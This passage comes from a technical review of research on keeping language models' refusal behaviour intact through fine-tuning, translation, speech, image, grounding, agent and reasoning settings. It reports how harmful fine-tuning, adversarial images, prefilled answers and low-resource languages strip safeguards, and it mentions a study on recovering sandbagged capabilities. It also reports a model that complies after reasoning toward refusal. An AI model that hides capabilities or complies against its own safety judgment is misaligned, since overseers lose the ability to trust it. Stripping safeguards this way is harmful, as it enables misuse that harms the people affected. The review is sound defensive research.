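Suppose the only recorded input is (3, 4). Its null space is the direction (0.8, −0.6), because 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. A benign input of (2, 1) extends 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 unit in that direction, so the adapter receives (0.8, −0.6) and can learn from it. It receives nothing from (3, 4). If the adapters in every layer receive nothing from the recorded prompts, the whole model processes those prompts exactly as before. With many prompts, few directions will be perpendicular to all the recorded inputs, so the method also has to use nearly perpendicular ones, which makes the guarantee approximate. The guarantee doesn't cover new harmful prompts, though their inputs are expected to resemble the recorded ones.

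GuardSpace also starts the adapter from the parts of the original weights that contribute least to processing harmful prompts, but the projection provides most of the protection. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 4.4% of malicious prompts before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on GSM8K data with 10% harmful examples, the rate was 56.0% with ordinary adapters, 3.6% with GuardSpace and 52.0% with GuardSpace minus the projection. Arithmetic accuracy was 28.0% with GuardSpace and 23.8% with ordinary adapters. With 120 prompts for the projection, the unsafe rate was 24.8%, but with 220 or more it was about 4% to 6%.

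On GSM8K with no harmful examples, the setting closest to an ordinary customer's, fine-tuning harmed safety less. The unsafe rate was 8.8% with ordinary adapters, 2.8% with GuardSpace and 2.4% with an older defense called AsFT, so GuardSpace's main advantage is on contaminated data. Its evaluation measures harmfulness and task accuracy, so it would not detect a change in over-refusal. Borderline prompts probably share many directions with harmful ones, so the projection may also preserve the original model's mistaken refusals.

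### Replaying safety examples

A provider can also mix safety examples into the customer's data, a method known as replay. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested two ways of using these examples while a model learned three tasks in succession: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. The replay set had 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts with helpful answers.

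In supervised replay, the model learns to imitate the supplied refusals and answers. In distillation, it learns to reproduce the scores that the original model gave to every possible next token. If the original model scored "Sorry" at 5 and "Sure" at 3, and the fine-tuned model scores both at 4, the average squared error over these two tokens is 1. Reducing this error pulls the model back toward its original behavior, whether or not that behavior was safe.

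The table gives percentages after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. The harmful requests are plain HarmBench ones with no disguise.

| | Mistral-7B: harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B: OR-Bench hard subset refused | Llama-3-8B: harmful requests answered | Llama-3-8B: OR-Bench hard subset refused | Llama-3-8B: XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
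| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

After further fine-tuning without replay, Llama-3 answered far more harmful requests, but it also answered most of the harmless prompts it had previously refused. This fits a general rise in compliance, and it means that some of the refusals a customer removes by accident are ones the developer would want removed.

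Supervised replay made both models very safe but much more likely to refuse harmless prompts. Distillation changed Llama-3 very little, so it stayed fairly safe. Mistral also changed little and still answered about half of harmful requests. Performance on the customer's tasks was similar with every method, so a customer who checked only those tasks would not notice these differences. A replay set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts lowered Mistral's refusals on OR-Bench by 11 to 15 points in two task orders but raised its rate of harmful answers by 1 to 6 points.

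The researchers also measured how far each model's refusal direction had turned, and the results complicate the case for holding this direction in place. Mistral's direction barely turned after distillation (its cosine similarity to the original was 0.976), yet the model answered 46.7% of harmful requests. The direction turned much further both with supervised replay (0.718) and with no replay (0.737), but the model answered 1.0% of harmful requests in the first case and 69.6% in the second.

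In Llama-3, supervised replay also made refusal less dependent on the refusal direction. Removing the model's own refusal direction eliminated 71% of its refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay. Ordinary refusal examples had apparently strengthened other routes to refusal. Some methods try to do the same by disturbing hidden states during training. RefusalGuard's approach makes most sense when the original model already refuses what it should and little else, because preserving its refusal signal also preserves its mistakes.

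### Holding the first word and the whole refusal

SafeHold, the method in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, needs only eight harmful prompts from the provider. At each training step, it adds two losses to the customer's own loss. The first is the KL divergence between the current and original models' predictions for the first token of the answer to each prompt. The second is an imitation loss on a complete written refusal. Both losses are computed from the model's outputs, so the hidden states can change as long as the predictions stay the same.

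The second loss addresses a weakness the researchers found after harmful fine-tuning. They grouped requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by how likely the fine-tuned model was to open with a refusal. Where that probability was between 0.6 and 0.9, 52 of 68 requests still ended in harmful content, as did 22 of 32 where it was above 0.9. In ordinary chat models, an answer that opens with a refusal usually remains a refusal, but this evidently stops being true once the model has learned harmful continuations.

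The main tests used 300 examples, all harmful, a much harsher condition than a typical customer's data. Averaged over five models and three sets of requests for malicious code, attack success fell from 95.1% with no defense to 23.1% with SafeHold. With the best of five other defenses, average attack success was 24 points higher than with SafeHold. Models with SafeHold fully refused only 2.7% of XSTest's safe prompts, and their success rate on programming problems was 10 percentage points higher than that of undefended models. Using both losses worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and test.

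Training on eight prompts with a loss on text achieved most of what one might have expected to require controlling the hidden states, though nearly a quarter of the harmful requests still succeeded. The damaged models' hidden states still separated harmful from benign requests almost perfectly, so preserving that separation would not have been enough.

### Do representation-level losses last longer?

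The most direct comparison comes from Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, who also fine-tuned models on just ten harmful examples. Their comparison covers RR, RepBend, and ordinary adapters on a chat model with no further safety training. The table gives percentages, and attack success is averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Gemma-2-9B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K accuracy |
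|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapters | 71.5 | 70.2 | 76.0 |
| RR | 23.8 | 26.8 | 73.0 |
| RepBend | 12.3 | 15.0 | 70.5 |
| RefusalGuard | 1.6 | 2.4 | 67.0 |

RR and RepBend left the models far safer than refusal training alone, which is encouraging but doesn't show that their protection lasts longer. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers applied RR and RepBend before the harmful fine-tuning or during it. The result measures durability only if they were applied before. Otherwise, it shows only that these losses can counteract ten harmful examples while they are still active. RR and RepBend also received safety data that the ordinary model did not, and supervised replay shows how much extra refusal examples can achieve on their own.

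The last column shows that the safer a method was, the lower its arithmetic accuracy. Part of the difference may therefore arise because some methods make a model harder to change in general, so that it also learns less from harmful examples, without protecting refusal in particular. This is unlikely to be the full explanation for RefusalGuard, since accuracy fell by only about two points in its benign tests, but those tests did not include RR or RepBend.

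*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports an experiment on an ability that a model was hiding, rather than on refusal. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden ability when RR protected it, compared with at least 90% without RR. However, later training appears to reverse the effects of RMU, the method RR extends, quite easily.

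The evidence suggests that reshaping representations adds some extra resistance to small amounts of harmful training, but it doesn't establish what happens with ordinary customer data. Cao and colleagues did not compare safety-training methods. To settle the question, researchers could train copies of one base model, each with a different method (refusal training, recovery examples, RR or X-Boundary), then fine-tune each copy on Alpaca with several seeds. They would need to count harmful answers, mistaken refusals and garbled text. They would also need to intervene on the hidden states, because a model that behaves safely in tests can still be vulnerable internally (the audit gap).

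The methods may fail differently, because benign fine-tuning mainly weakens the signal just before the answer begins, while RR also acts on states inside harmful answers, which benign data rarely produce. A customer's fine-tuning might therefore remove an RR model's polite refusals but leave the later breakdown in place. Such a model would start to answer a harmful request and then produce nonsense, and it would do the same with any harmless request it had not learned to distinguish from a harmful one.

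## Tests in other languages, media and kinds of model

Most of the experiments described so far used English text and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. People also write to models in Swahili, speak to them, show them pictures and let them operate software. Safety training can fail in each of these settings even when it works well on English text.

### Languages with little training text

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. In ten high-resource languages, which each make up over 1% of a large archive of web pages, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests on average. In six low-resource languages, each below 0.1%, they refused 43.9% of harmful requests and only 9.8% of harmless ones. From the high-resource to the low-resource languages, the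 refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 85.6% to 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 94.5% to 70.3% for Gemma-2-9B.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* attributes such failures to the weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts in low-resource languages. Its method, SMO, measures how far each training example falls short of the separation found in English and uses that shortfall as a training signal. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, SMO lowered attack success in low-resource languages to near zero, and general multilingual performance stayed strong. *The Hidden Space of Safety* (2025) earlier found large differences between languages in the hidden states of seven models.

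Aziz and colleagues disagree about the cause. They computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. In most languages, a random harmful prompt outscored a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower overall, so many could fall below the level that leads to refusal, as with a monitor after fine-tuning. For example, if that level were 5, and harmful prompts averaged 9 in English but 3.5 in Swahili, the average harmful prompt would reach it only in English. It would still outscore the average harmless prompt in both languages if those averages were 1 in English and 0 in Swahili.

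The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In this example, the gap between the group averages shrinks from 8 to 3.5, which would count as poor separation if measured by distance. The accounts differ in practice on whether a developer needs to teach the model the distinction again or only adjust how strongly it responds.

To test the repair that needs fewer resources, Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on hidden states and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. While the model runs, the system adds the harmfulness direction to prompts that the classifier labels harmful and removes it from the rest. In the six low-resource languages, the refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones. The models still failed to refuse about a third of harmful requests. In Gemma, 93.7% of these failures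 were classifier errors. In Qwen, 67.8% occurred even though the classifier was right and the system had added the direction, so adjusting the classifier's threshold would not have prevented them.

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety training in a few languages could carry over to others. They found that translations of the same question have similar hidden states in the middle layers, while early and late layers group prompts mainly by language. Their method trains a small classifier at the layer where prompts group most by meaning rather than language, then trains the model to answer with the classifier's output as an extra input. LASA uses the same kind of loss as KTO, a preference method that needs only answers labeled good or bad. The training data covered only English, Chinese and Korean. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over two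 sets of harmful requests.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: ten languages | Llama-3.1-8B: Swahili | Qwen2.5-7B: ten languages | Qwen2.5-7B: Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.7 | 52.0 | 18.8 | 71.0 |
| SFT | 8.5 | 41.5 | 8.9 | 59.0 |
| KTO | 4.4 | 22.0 | 10.7 | 65.0 |
| LASA | 2.8 | 12.0 | 4.1 | 19.0 |

Ordinary training helped Qwen little in Swahili, which is not visible in the averages. The choice of layer also mattered. With the classifier at Llama's last layer, the average attack success rate was 8.0%, worse than with KTO alone. The main tests measured attack success and general ability, so they do not show whether LASA makes models refuse more harmless requests.

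LASA reads the hidden states but has no loss that specifies where they should be. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a loss to make the states for the same prompt in different languages point in similar directions. But *MPO* (2025), a form of preference training with no loss on hidden states, also separated safe from unsafe responses more clearly in Swahili.

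How well safety carries over from English varies by language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) identified the neurons most relevant to safety in each language and found that they overlap unevenly. Amplifying them reduced harmful answers in languages where they matched the English ones and worked less well in others. In Zou and colleagues' tests, RR also protected against a multilingual attack, reducing its average success rate from 19.3% to 3.5% on Llama-3-8B and from 34.1% to 7.3% on Mistral-7B. These averages don't show how well RR worked in any one language.

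### Spoken requests

A model that accepts speech usually combines a chat model with an audio encoder, which turns sound into hidden states. Training the combination can weaken the chat model's refusals. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, tried to restore these refusals in three generations of Qwen audio models. They converted 700 harmful questions to speech, and 700 harmless versions that differed by only a few words. For instance, a question about teaching a dog to kill cats became one about teaching it to befriend them.

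Their method, RRS, gives each question a target for its final hidden state, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. The researchers prompted the original model to refuse the harmful questions and averaged the difference between the resulting states and those of the harmless questions. They kept only the numbers in this difference that most increase the score of the word "I", with which these models begin a refusal. Suppose the difference is (1, 2, 0.5) and the weights for "I" are (2, −1, 1). The contributions are 2, −2 and 0.5, so the method drops the middle number and keeps (1, 0, 0.5). Adding this vector to a harmful question's original state gives its target and raises the score of "I" by 2.5, while for harmless questions the vector is subtracted. Training reduces the squared distance to these targets and penalizes large changes in the model's weights.

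The researchers also tried four kinds of SFT. The best one trained the model on only the first word of the answer, using the same questions. The table compares this version with RRS, in percent, on spoken questions accompanied by a text prompt.

| | Qwen-Audio: harmful answers | Qwen-Audio: harmless refused | Qwen2-Audio: harmful answers | Qwen2-Audio: harmless refused | Qwen2.5-Omni: harmful answers | Qwen2.5-Omni: harmless refused |
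|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.7 | 1.1 | 28.1 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| SFT on the first word | 7.6 | 7.8 | 2.6 | 10.1 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| RRS | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

RRS was about as safe as SFT on two of the models and less safe on Qwen2-Audio, but it led to far fewer mistaken refusals on all three. Conversation scores barely changed on the two newer models but fell from 6.03 to 5.43 out of 10 on Qwen-Audio. The researchers used results on the same benchmark to choose how many numbers to keep for each model, which may slightly overstate how well RRS works.

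The training data again had a large effect. Qwen-Audio refused 7.8% of harmless questions after SFT with the matched harmless questions, 18.1% after SFT with unrelated harmless questions, and 85.5% after SFT with recovery examples.

RRS applies its loss only to the hidden state that determines the first word, so it could produce the same shallow alignment as ordinary refusal training, even though it trains on hidden states. The tests could not reveal this weakness because they used only plain harmful questions, without disguised requests or answers already begun by an attacker.

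### Images that carry an attack

Attackers can also steer the answers of models that accept images by making small changes to a picture. Zou and colleagues applied RR to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, after adding harmful and harmless image examples to the training data. To attack it, they adjusted each image over 1,000 steps until the model became likely to begin a compliant answer. Each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by at most 32. They tested 133 harmful requests and judged the answers by hand.

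The model with RR complied with 84% fewer requests than the original, and 85% fewer than the original with a safety prompt, so the prompt evidently gave almost no protection. Its scores on two tests of image understanding and conversation stayed within 0.5% of the original's, while the safety prompt lowered the conversation score by 3.3%.

This is strong evidence that RR can work beyond text. But the attack was designed only to produce a compliant opening, and RR is designed to interrupt an answer after that point. Schwinn and Geisler later defeated the text versions of RR with attacks better suited to it, and an equivalent attack on images would be a harder test. The experiment also did not compare RR with a model trained to refuse the same image requests through ordinary fine-tuning.

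### Ordinary fine-tuning that moves hidden states

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, show what ordinary fine-tuning can do with images. Visual grounding means pointing to something in a picture by giving the coordinates of a point or box, which a robot or other software can act on. They built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests with the same image and question in each pair, but one request asked for an answer in words and the other for a location. For example, a model might refuse to say which part of a room would let someone inject drugs unnoticed, yet draw a box around it.

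All five models tested refused less often when asked for a location than when asked for an answer in words. On direct harm, the average refusal rate was 62.9% for answers in words and 19.4% for locations. The rates were 75.9% and 16.7% on questions that invite social stereotypes, and 43.8% and 12.7% on physical dangers involving robots.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B on 120 to 300 refusals, 1,400 to 2,200 harmless examples with helpful answers, and 1,548 ordinary grounding tasks. The loss used only the written output. One version of each model refuses in plain text, and the other also returns meaningless coordinates so that other software can still read its output. The average refusal rate for harmful grounding requests rose by 76 to 90 percentage points across the four versions.

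The researchers measured hidden states at the prompt's last token along a refusal direction to see what had changed inside the models. They set the scale so that the average harmless text prompt is at 0 and the average harmful one is at 1. The table covers the versions that refuse in plain text. All rows except the last two are percentages.

| | Qwen3-VL-8B: before | Qwen3-VL-8B: after | VisionReasoner-7B: before | VisionReasoner-7B: after |
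|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm, grounding refused | 9.7 | 96.5 | 3.9 | 97.4 |
| Stereotypes, grounding refused | 15.0 | 92.8 | 0.6 | 95.8 |
| Physical danger, grounding refused | 4.9 | 68.9 | 3.0 | 85.4 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking questions refused | 15.3 | 24.7 | 2.3 | 13.0 |
| Success on ordinary grounding | 65.5 | 65.4 | 62.4 | 64.1 |
| Position of harmful grounding requests | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
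| Position of harmless grounding requests | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Harmful requests moved well towards the refusal region, while harmless ones shifted slightly but stayed near the harmless average. Methods that apply a loss to hidden states aim for this pattern, but here fine-tuning on written examples alone produced it. The training data included no physical danger, so the improvement was not limited to the kinds of harm seen in training. A developer therefore doesn't always need a representation-level loss to move harmful and harmless states differently. Anyone who proposes one should show that it provides a benefit beyond that of well-chosen fine-tuning data.

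When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL only on refusals of questions that called for a text answer, it refused at most 3.0% of harmful grounding requests in any of the three areas, less than before training. Training on refusals of grounding requests also improved its refusals of text questions. Without harmless examples in the training data to counteract over-refusal, the model refused every harmless grounding request about people.

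The result is limited evidence against losses on hidden states. The researchers didn't test attacks designed to get past the new refusals, and RR's main advantage over refusal training appears under such attacks. The position at the last token may also partly reflect the refusal the model is about to write. Over-refusal on the separate test of suspicious-looking questions rose by about 10 points in both models, which is unexpected given how little the harmless states shifted.

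### Harmful function calls

An AI agent acts by writing function calls, short commands that make other software send a message or open a web page. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and gave Llama-3-8B the functions it would need to carry them out. The model could decide whether to call a function in one setting, but had to begin its answer with a function's name in another. The second setting resembles an attack in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer.

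RR made the model safer in both settings. With forced calls, it reduced compliance by 84% and 83% compared with baselines without RR, without lowering the model's score on a standard test of ordinary function calls. The researchers had added function calls to both the harmful and the benign training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether RR trained only on conversation would protect an agent. The grounding results suggest it might not, since refusals learned in one output format failed to carry over to another.

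The test measured whether the model complied with an openly harmful request, not whether an agent could complete a harmful task over many steps. It also didn't cover instructions hidden in a web page that an agent reads while doing something harmless. A garbled function call will usually do nothing, but broken-off output is a particular problem for agents because a model that breaks down partway through a legitimate task may leave it half finished.

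### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so harmful content can appear in either part. *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) applied RR to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model with weak safety training, using 3,724 harmful questions with harmful reasoning and answers as the harmful data. The paper's own method uses only text. It trains the model to begin its reasoning on harmful prompts with "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the reasoning alone. For this model, training took 20 steps on 40 harmful prompts and 40 mathematics problems.

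The table gives percentages. The average covers five kinds of attack, including the three in the rows above it.

| | Original model | RR | NPO | SAFEPATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | 37.3 | 1.7 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Harmful answers, BeaverTails | 36.2 | 62.2 | 31.1 | 7.7 |
| Attack success, prompts rewritten by a model | 95.0 | 93.8 | 91.3 | 26.3 |
| Attack success, translated requests | 16.4 | 59.3 | 31.7 | 1.3 |
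| Attack success, reasoning begun by the attacker | 18.1 | 51.7 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| Average of five attacks | 52.6 | 62.1 | 36.7 | 8.8 |
| Competition mathematics solved (AIME 2024) | 53.3 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

RR almost eliminated harmful answers to plain StrongREJECT requests but made the model less safe on average under attack. The most surprising failure was against attackers who wrote the start of the model's reasoning, since RR had worked especially well in ordinary chat models against attackers who wrote the start of the answer.

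Poor settings could explain much of this, because Jeung and colleagues kept the original paper's settings, which other groups found often fail on a new model. The results on translated requests are also hard to interpret, because several other defenses made them worse too. The comparison shows that RR's results on chat models can't be assumed to hold for reasoning models, but it doesn't show that a tuned version would fail. SAFEPATH's results also call for caution, because its evaluation covered harmful requests, knowledge, mathematics and programming but not borderline prompts.

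A model can also conclude in its reasoning that it should refuse, then comply anyway. VisionReasoner-7B writes its reasoning before it gives coordinates. On the stereotype questions, Shayegani and colleagues found that it argued for refusal in its reasoning 64.5% of the time, yet it located a person in over 99% of cases. After training with refusals placed in the reasoning, it argued for refusal 94.6% of the time and refused in 83.8% of cases. On direct harm and physical danger, the original model rarely argued for refusal, so the failure was already present in its reasoning.

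### Larger models

Yang and colleagues ran the widest test of model size, applying LASA to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion. Average attack success across ten languages was about 4% in each model, although the Qwen3 models ran with reasoning switched off. The classifier was also better at recognizing harmful Swahili requests in models with more knowledge in Swahili. A curve relating recognition to knowledge fitted the Qwen2.5 models almost perfectly, but it had three adjustable constants and covered only one model family.

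LASA mainly reads hidden states, so its success at 32 billion parameters is only indirect evidence for methods that change them. The largest models in the tests of RR, RepBend and X-Boundary described earlier had 14 billion parameters. A layer chosen for one model may not suit another. The layer where meaning dominated most was 44% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, 68% through Qwen2.5-7B and 45% through Qwen2.5-32B, so a developer can't infer it from a model's size or family.

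Large commercial models share some of the weaknesses that these methods try to fix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 86.0% of the harmful requests about physical danger when asked for a text answer but only 39.6% when asked for a location. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused between 3.7% and 7.7% of harmful grounding requests across the three areas. Shayegani and colleagues could observe only these two models' behavior, because outside researchers can't read a closed model's hidden states or train on them. Direct evidence about representation-level losses at that scale would therefore have to come from the companies that build the models.
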